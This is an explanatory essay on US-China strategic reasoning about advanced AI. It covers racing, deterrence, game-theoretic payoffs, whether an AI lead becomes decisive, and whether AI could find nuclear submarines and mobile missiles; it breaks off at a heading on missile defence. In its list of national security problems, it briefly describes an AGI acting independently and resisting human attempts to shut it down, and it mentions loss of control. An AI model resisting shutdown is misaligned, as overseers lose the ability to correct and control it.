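# How States Reason About Advanced AI: Racing, Preventive Attack, Deterrence and Restraint

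## What planners must decide, and the concepts they use

Strategists who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask how states will behave if their leaders believe that the first country to build it will gain a large and perhaps permanent lead. Most of this work concerns the United States and China. Scholars and officials developed most of its concepts during the Cold War to understand how two nuclear-armed rivals might avoid a war that neither wanted.

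Jim Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, presented *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. He asked what Washington would do if a leading AI company announced, in the next few years, that its upcoming model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans in the field. Such a workforce could find and exploit flaws in a rival's software, or fix flaws in its owner's, on a scale that no existing agency can match.

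A government in that position has four broad options, which it can combine. It can race, by putting the programmers to work for its armed forces and helping the company stay ahead. It can obstruct its rival by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, by sabotage or, at the extreme, by a preventive attack, which aims to stop the rival from becoming stronger in the longer run. It can deter, by threatening a response severe enough that the rival doesn't build or use the capability. Or it can hold back, by delaying the model or offering the rival an agreement that limits both sides. The country without the million programmers has the same four options, but less time and worse information.

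The choice depends heavily on how much planners think the leading state will gain. A few months' head start in finding software flaws is a first-mover advantage, perhaps a modest one. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. National leaders who expect a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may accept dangers that a few months' head start would not justify.

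### Planning before the facts are in

Mitre's question introduced a discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks of economic and military value. Definitions vary somewhat. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor define the term. Most describe AI that can perform a general range of important tasks at or above the human level, with some autonomy. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A model that could only write software, however well, would not count as AGI or superintelligence, so a government could face Mitre's question before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

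Experts disagree about how soon superintelligence could arrive. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that many leaders of the companies building the most capable models expect performance to keep rising predictably with more data, larger models and more computing power. If it does, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, though other researchers are more sceptical. Mitre argued for planning anyway, on the grounds that AGI is plausible and its consequences would be profound. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from an expert workshop, likewise urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

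Planning also makes sense regardless of the forecasts, because rival leaders will act on what they believe. Mitre told the senators that perceptions of AGI's feasibility, and of the advantage it might bring, could matter as much as the technology. Karl Mueller argues similarly in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, fear that a rival was close to doing so could prompt an attack. An American planner who is certain that AGI is decades away still needs a plan for Chinese leaders who think otherwise.

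Mitre and a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, sorted the dangers into five problems:

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly yield a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to reply in kind.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change what military strength consists of, for instance by favouring large numbers over precision. The state that adopts it best could then gain more than the state that invents it.
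3. Empowered non-experts: AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
4. Artificial entities: an AGI might act with enough independence to count as a player in its own right, and might resist human attempts to shut it down.
5. Instability: the pursuit of AGI might itself bring on a conflict, whether or not anyone reaches it.

In a talk that the research company NSI summarised in June 2025, Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems could make another worse. For example, a country that races to get a wonder weapon first may frighten its rival and leave its own engineers less time to make the system controllable. Mitre therefore advised the government first to prepare by learning what the technology can do, letting military users experiment with it, and drawing up plans for a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

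### Anarchy and the security dilemma

No authority can enforce a bargain between the United States and China. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a common government rather than disorder. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributed part of Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War to anarchy. Japan needed supplies from abroad, and no international body could guarantee them in wartime, so Japan tried to control the places that produced them. Anarchy also weakens promises, because even leaders who intend to keep an agreement cannot bind their successors.

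Under anarchy, steps one state takes for its own safety can make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind, a problem known as the security dilemma. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but a navy can also be used to attack. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and stop German trade. When Germany built a powerful navy, British ministers saw it as a weapon that could open the way to an invasion, and they often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

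The dilemma is milder for a state that could survive being wrong. Jervis's example is the American argument over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The two sides disagreed about how much harm coming second would do. A state that believes AI brings decisive advantage will estimate that harm at its maximum.

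### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent by threat. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes an attack look likely to fail. If an ally's territory has a strong garrison, for example, an invader can't expect a quick, easy conquest. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker even if the attack succeeds, such as through economic sanctions or the bombing of targets far from the battlefield. Some theorists trust denial more, because an attacker can count the troops in a garrison but has to guess whether the defender would carry out a punishment.

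Mueller applies both forms of deterrence to AI. A state can harden or conceal the facilities where it develops AGI, which is denial, or promise to retaliate against anyone who attacks them. But a state must know who attacked it to retaliate, and the victim of a cyberattack or quiet sabotage may not know. Mueller therefore adds reassurance, steps that give a rival credible reason to believe it will not be attacked or subjugated. Mazarr and colleagues give a historical reason to take reassurance seriously. Leaders compare an attack with their other options, so a threat may do little to deter a government that thinks waiting is worse. In 1979, Soviet leaders so feared losing a client state in Afghanistan that they played down the risks of invading it.

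Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a surprise attack, so owning the weapons is not enough. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) disputed a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He argued that even if the United States dispersed the bombers to ten sites and gave them very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it. A retaliatory force must meet six requirements, and it fails if it misses any one of them: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the first strike, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

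*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Graham Allison, 1968) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's general conclusion that peace is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back, because no rational leader would then choose to attack first. Equal arsenals are not enough if each side could wipe out the other's by firing first.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

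Schelling's reasoning belongs to game theory. A game is a model that lists the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values the result. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Planners were reasoning in roughly this way before the theory existed. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would still have been spent. The memorandum's author, W. G. Nicholson, recommended building, but he never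 considered the case in which neither country built. Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis.

An example with invented numbers shows why the missing case matters. Suppose that Britain's payoffs are as follows, that Russia's mirror them, and that a railway costs slightly more than having the only one is worth.

| | Russia builds | Russia does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Britain builds | −2 | −1 |
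| Britain does not build | −6 | 0 |

This game has two equilibria. If neither country builds, each gets 0 and would lose by building. If both build, each gets −2 and would fall to −6 by stopping alone. Britain's best choice therefore depends on p, the probability it assigns to Russia building. Staying out gives Britain −6p on average, while building gives −2p − (1 − p), or −1 − p. Building is better once p exceeds one in five. Britain would then pay for a railway it would rather do without, because of a guess about Russia that might be wrong.

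If the payoff for building alone rises from −1 to +1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Britain does better by building no matter what Russia does, and the same is true for Russia, so both build and end at −2 when they could have had 0. This small increase in the value of a lead means that trust is no longer enough, because each state would build even if it were sure the other would not.

### What the rational-actor assumption leaves out

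The railway game treats "Britain" as a single player. Allison called this the rational policy model, in which a nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would bring. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of formal models of conflict, acknowledges that its basic setting is simplified. It assumes two unified actors, no misperceptions, and war as a costly lottery that ends the game, though other models relax each assumption. These simplifications let a reader check every step of an argument, but they can mislead anyone who uses the model to predict what a particular government will do.

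Allison compared foreign policy to a chess game seen only on a screen. Several organisations might each be moving their own pieces by routine, or several players might be bargaining over every move, but the viewer assumes that one person is moving them all. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the American fleet commander had received a war warning and reports that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes. A single rational actor would have moved the fleet out of harbour and sent up air patrols, but on the day of the attack the Navy followed the same routine as the day before.

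American policy towards Anthropic in 2026 was also hard to read as the work of a single player, because domestic quarrels, security fears and bureaucratic delay were all shaping it at once. Segal recounts that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while its Claude model was supporting military operations in Iran. Anthropic had also built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. White House officials opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to it, according to Futurism's *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*, and one source cited worries that the government would be left short of computing capacity. Technology chiefs in federal agencies told Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, that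 they had no clear direction on how to obtain or use the model.

Even a united government can misjudge its rival or the technology, a problem known as misperception. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO alliance. Jervis observed that anyone reasoning this way would take a Soviet objection as proof of aggressive plans and overlook the possibility that Moscow was simply afraid.

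Estimates of AI can diverge just as widely. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists, in a letter that the Associated Press also covered, called the Mythos models "quite good" at such work but not uniquely so. A planner who starts from Warner's account will see a wonder weapon close at hand, while one who starts from the letter will see a capability that rivals may already have.

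Finally, the state may not own the AI systems its plans depend on. Segal contrasts about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, and judges that the leading companies understand their systems better than regulators do. Segal says China's policy of military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of such technology to its armed forces. An American president who wants to race, or to hold back, must first persuade, pay or compel a company. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government's concern did not warrant the order, but complied by switching off both models for all customers.

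## Whether a lead in AI could become lasting dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts his definition. An actor, such as a state or company, has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are enough for "complete world domination", whether or not it uses them. A state that could subdue every rival but one would not meet this definition.

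A first-mover advantage can fall far short of lasting dominance. A state that can read its rival's encrypted messages for six months gains from being first, but the rival can recover by changing its codes. A wonder weapon, meaning a single capability that beats existing defences, does not guarantee control over other states either. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, yet it could not dictate Soviet policy. Power can also shift gradually, without a surprise weapon, as one country's economy or armed forces outgrow those of other countries over many years. This may end in domination if it goes on long enough.

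*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that an AI "superweapon" could give a state. Subnuclear dominance would let the state subdue its adversaries while leaving their nuclear deterrent intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would also overturn the nuclear balance, leaving rivals at that state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly is clearly a decisive strategic advantage, because a rival that can still destroy the leading state's cities can refuse its demands.

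### The five premises

Bostrom and Hendrycks and colleagues treat such an advantage as a real possibility, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a military lead could become decisive without any "godlike" advances. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, since it could speed up every later military invention. The full argument needs five premises:

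1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. A lead of a few months therefore widens.
3. The leader can convert better AI into military or economic power.
4. Rivals cannot copy, steal or offset the lead in time.
5. The leader is willing to use its advantage.

Suppose a planner gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it drops to about 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a planner may find even an 8 per cent chance of subjugation alarming. But someone who has shown only that AI is improving fast still has to support most of the premises.

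### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The evidence that AI speeds up AI research became much stronger in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Greater use of AI in research could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

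Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster the company's researchers must be working. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation goes as follows:

- Capabilities depend on the computing power used in training and on the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms alone explain the doubling, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times.
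- Researchers need both their own labour and computing power for experiments to find better algorithms. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, so that output varies with the square root of labour multiplied by computing power.
- With computing power unchanged, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
- Researchers find the easy ideas first, so the labour boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is about tenfold.

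Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost, which is consistent with this. But researchers are poor judges of their own speed. In July 2026, METR listed earlier self-reported estimates of about fourfold and about twofold, and noted that both sources urged great caution in interpreting them.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the doubling. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's models went through a similar change in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same one-time gain later. If so, the doubling is poor evidence for a feedback loop and also shows a follower catching up.

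Progress is also uneven across research tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. AI can still speed up a laboratory a great deal, because much of the work is code and experiments that people can check. But people would still choose the questions, which would limit how fast the whole process could run.

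### Whether a lead of months would widen

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026, bears on the next premise. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, a measure of how well they predict the next piece of text, where lower is better. On the usual natural-logarithm scale, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means it gave the correct next piece a typical probability of 37 per cent. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at a score of 0.76, or about 47 per cent.

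*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to log-perplexity scores. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

If a follower always reaches each score six months after the leader, its score at any moment is 0.011 worse than the leader's at the old pace. At the new pace it is 0.078 worse, almost the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Faster progress therefore means that the same delay leaves a larger gap between the two models' scores. It lengthens the delay only if the follower can't speed up too, for example because it has too few chips to run AI researchers of its own.

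Whether the new pace will last depends on what caused it. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation to a smaller degree, though it says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts that it's possible. If catching up explains most of the jump, planners shouldn't project the recent pace far into the future.

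They would have more reason to do so if AI's self-improvement became self-sustaining. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. Progress accelerates if each improvement leads to a larger one (10 per cent, then 12, then 14.4) and levels off if each leads to a smaller one (10 per cent, then 8, then 6.4). Davidson thinks recent evidence greatly strengthens the case that better AI supplies more research labour. The step from labour to research is the weak point, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. Davidson considers full automation of AI research much closer than before, but thinks it is far from inevitable that explosive progress would follow.

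Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model also provides some direct evidence about followers. Microsoft tested it on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 0.059 behind the 0.76 at which the mathematical results began, or about four and a half months of progress at the 2026 pace. But Microsoft is a rich American company with ample access to chips, so its result is only weak evidence about a Chinese developer under export controls.

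### Converting better AI into power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, disputes the idea that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives. In some cases this may prove unworkable. Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

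- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend, or loss of control over it
- downstream political effects

AGI could also weaken the country that gets it first. A loss of control might do its earliest damage there, and so might political turmoil if AI displaced many workers. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society and preserve cohesion. A planner who counts only new weapons and faster growth will therefore overestimate what the leader gains.

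Aschenbrenner puts great weight on economic growth, which he thinks AI and robots could raise to tens of per cent a year, so that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would dwarf the others. Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI raises the leader's growth to 30 per cent a year while the rival's stays at 3 per cent. After ten years the leader's economy is about ten times as large. But if the rival also reaches 30 per cent after two years, the leader's economy stays about 1.6 times as large. By most estimates the American economy had a bigger lead than that over the Soviet one during the Cold War, yet the United States could not impose its will on the Soviet Union.

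The gap could widen further if growth keeps accelerating. The online essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy expands. The leader would then grow faster than its rival until any limits set in, and a two-year lead could make its economy enormously larger. The leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The essay sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

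The military route could be quicker, but its obstacles are easier to identify. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an analysis from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, argues that AGI would outperform people by making better and faster decisions, but that existing political and military realities would limit the value of those decisions. For example, a commander who instantly finds the best plan still has to move ships and ammunition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite similar work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think states are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast factories can produce them.

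Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would multiply rapidly and produce billions of drones. That might happen eventually, but a country has to build the first factories with the workers, machines and electricity it already has. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes advocates of racing for treating AI models as decisive and neglecting manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics. This criticism is fair for a lead of months but weaker for a lead of many years, because AI could help build up all four in that time.

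### Invention and diffusion

A country can invent a technology and still gain less from it than a rival that uses it more widely. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers raised a country's power as they spread through many industries, and that this spread depended on a broad supply of engineers who could adapt them. In his account, the United States overtook Britain by using machine-based manufacturing widely, although Germany led in some of the most advanced industries of the time.

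Kapoor and colleagues apply a related argument to AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), written earlier by two of the three, calls even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet "normal" in this sense.

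If they are right, the country that invents the technology could still lose the larger contest. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, points out that China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024 and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries together. A Chinese factory owner with a slightly worse model might put it to use sooner than an American owner with the best one.

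The opposing view is that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues, who attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, think it ignores organisations, regulation and society. But part of it is plausible. If a shortage of engineers slowed the spread of earlier technologies, AI could ease that shortage because, unlike electricity, it can do engineering. It could write the software that connects an old factory to a new system, or coach the staff who run it. AI can do much less to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, or to deal with voters who don't want a power station nearby. Governments can also remove some obstacles themselves, and a frightened government may take only weeks to suspend rules that would otherwise delay its armed forces for years.

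Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that even they have trouble making full use of AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on standard tests, which mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark. The length of real work tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Software companies with the newest models and expert staff should be among the easiest places for AI to spread, so ministries and shipyards will probably take longer to adopt it.

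### Copying, stealing and offsetting

A rival can also try to erase the lead, though it may not need to catch up fully to stay independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to think that a state that reaches a certain level gains control over any rival even one level below. But control may require a much longer lead, such as level 30 against level 15, in which case a rival only a few levels behind would remain independent.

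How far a rival falls behind depends on how fast the leader advances and how often the rival copies its work. Suppose that a lead of 15 capability levels is decisive, the leader advances one level a month, and the rival makes no progress of its own but steals the leader's best model every six months. The gap never exceeds six levels. If AI research then speeds up to three levels a month, the gap reaches 15 levels five months after a theft, one month before the next. Espionage that once kept a rival close enough can therefore fail when the leader speeds up.

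A rival state could realistically steal a leader's AI at current levels of protection. Security researchers use a five-level scale on which only the top level would stop a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally at level two or three, and that no quick fix would raise them to level four or five within a few months. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first.

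Followers can also catch up legally by reading published research, hiring experienced staff, and training their own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite an argument by the researchers Miles Brundage and Werner that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over China at only two to three months, despite the controls on chips.

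None of these methods guarantees that a rival will catch up. A thief needs chips to run a stolen model and experts to improve it, and the leader may use its own AI to strengthen its security. If AI keeps finding more efficient algorithms, the leader may also avoid the diminishing returns that now help followers. A rival that expects copying to fail may instead try to offset the lead by relying on its nuclear weapons or sabotaging the leader's data centres.

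### Willingness to use the advantage

A state could hold a decisive strategic advantage and choose not to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that liberal democracies might not interfere much with other countries, or might use their position to spread democracy. They also point out that even if a state's AI followed instructions, people with bad intentions might, for example, seize control of it, or officials might hand over so many decisions to it that they could no longer take them back. Such dangers give a cautious state reason not to use its full power.

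This restraint would do little to reassure a rival, which can't be sure it will outlast the next election or leadership struggle. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a strategic monopoly could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. Willingness to dominate also matters less on the economic route, because a country that outgrows all others gains the ability to dominate them even if its leaders never set out to.

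### The case of the Mythos models

In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos models found flaws in classified US systems within hours. The models gave one American company a lead in a field with obvious military uses, but they were still far from the cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. An attacker must still turn a flaw into a working attack, reach the target, and do the same to many other targets before their owners repair them. Defenders can also use the models' skill to find and repair flaws in their own systems first.

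The US government nevertheless treated the models as a strategic asset. Its resistance to wider access and its June order against foreign users could help preserve a lead over foreign rivals. But the order also slowed diffusion at home, because the shutdown that followed cut off American customers who might have used the models for defence.

Other developers soon came close. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity from its models once their log-perplexity, a measure of how well they predict code, fell below 0.8. Microsoft's score was 0.819, about six weeks from that threshold at OpenAI's 2026 rate of improvement, although skill at predicting code is only a rough guide to skill at hacking.

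The lead provided by the Mythos models therefore looks more like a first-mover advantage than a decisive one. A larger or longer lead could let the leader do more damage, especially if it acted before rivals repaired their systems. Even then, the victim of a devastating cyberattack might be able to retaliate with submarines and missiles.

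## Whether advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at the mercy of a rival with better AI. The political scientist James Fearon, in his 2025 chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, illustrates this with North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. Today its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, with a far larger arsenal, has not persuaded it to disarm.

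Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger and more skilful side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. Faster growth or better drones would therefore give the leader in AI little leverage over a nuclear-armed rival when the rival's most important interests are at stake. They could still help the leader against countries without nuclear weapons, or in disputes over territory for which the rival would not risk nuclear war.

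All this depends on the weaker country keeping its second-strike capability. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani 2025) examines three ways AI might remove it. A state could find and destroy all its rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could build missile defences that stop whatever the rival fires back. Or it could disable the networks the rival's leaders use to detect an attack and order a response. A state that managed any of these might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

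### Why the attacker needs near-perfection

Suppose a country has 100 warheads in separate places, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survive is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6 per cent. The attacker needs a 99.3 per cent chance against each warhead to have a 50 per cent chance of destroying all 100, and 99.9 per cent against each to have a 90 per cent chance.

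In practice, whether one warhead survives depends partly on whether others do. If the country keeps its 100 warheads on five submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, the average number of surviving warheads is still five. But the chance that none survives rises to about 77 per cent, and in the other 23 per cent of cases at least 20 survive. In the extreme case, the survival of all the warheads depends on a single factor, such as whether the attacker's software can tell submarines from a new kind of decoy. The attack then has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 warheads and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none.

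Correlation therefore makes complete success more likely, but it also allows one hidden flaw to ruin the whole attack. Nuclear powers can reduce the attacker's chances by spreading their weapons across submarines, trucks, silos and aircraft, because a breakthrough against one type may not work against the others.

The three routes also reinforce one another. If the attacker in the first example has defences that stop 90 per cent of the surviving warheads, the chance that none gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to about 61 per cent. The same defences would let through about ten warheads in a full attack of 100.

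How much retaliation is enough to deter an attack is a political question. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in March 2026, Winter-Levy described two schools of thought. Most academic specialists think that being able to destroy 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons would mean little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. Members of the damage-limitation school, which has long shaped US policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If they are right, AI could affect a crisis well before a first strike could eliminate an enemy's ability to retaliate, by making American threats to escalate more believable.

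### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, and Britain relies entirely on submarines. AI could help find these submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. These include sonar, instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake at the surface. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine.

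Submarines are hard to detect because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that better signal processing generally can't make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean, partly because a more sensitive detector raises more false alarms. Suppose a navy divides an ocean into 10,000 patches, ten of which contain a submarine. A system that detects 99 per cent of the submarines but wrongly reports one in every 100 empty patches will produce about ten true reports and 100 false ones. The other side can cause more false reports by using decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

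Stefanick adds that the side hiding its submarines can use the same technology. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, known as bastions, where they can install and maintain sensors, mines and drones more easily than a distant enemy can. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reaches a similar conclusion. Of the technologies he examined, only AI processing of passive sonar signals improves detection, and the improvement is gradual. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that climate change is also helping submarines in most of the areas it covers, by shortening the range at which navies can detect them by sound.

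Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident. He thinks that a state with a large AI lead could afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites, and that certain lasers can detect submarines down to about 200 metres. But the lasers need clear weather, and the radar can detect only moving submarines, and only in some conditions, so a slow submarine under cloud might escape both.

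History also gives some reason for caution. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Navy never came close to being able to carry out a splendid first strike, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Secrecy makes it hard to know whether something similar is happening now. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist, called his conclusions about China's underwater drones and its "Transparent Oceans" initiative tentative because little information is public.

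Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI has a better chance of finding these, since satellites can see land and analysts can train the AI on the many photographs of such trucks in military parades. But the attacker must also hit the truck before it moves. Thirty minutes after it is spotted, a truck that drives at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the attacker can strike within ten minutes, the area falls to about 310 square kilometres, and far fewer warheads would cover it. If the truck doubles its speed, the area quadruples.

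*Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis, estimates that tracking trucks that carry nuclear missiles by space radar would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. It also finds that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest decoy trucks and nets over roads, for example. AI might make the satellites cheaper and better at recognising decoys, but a country can build decoys without advanced AI.

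### Building a near-perfect missile defence

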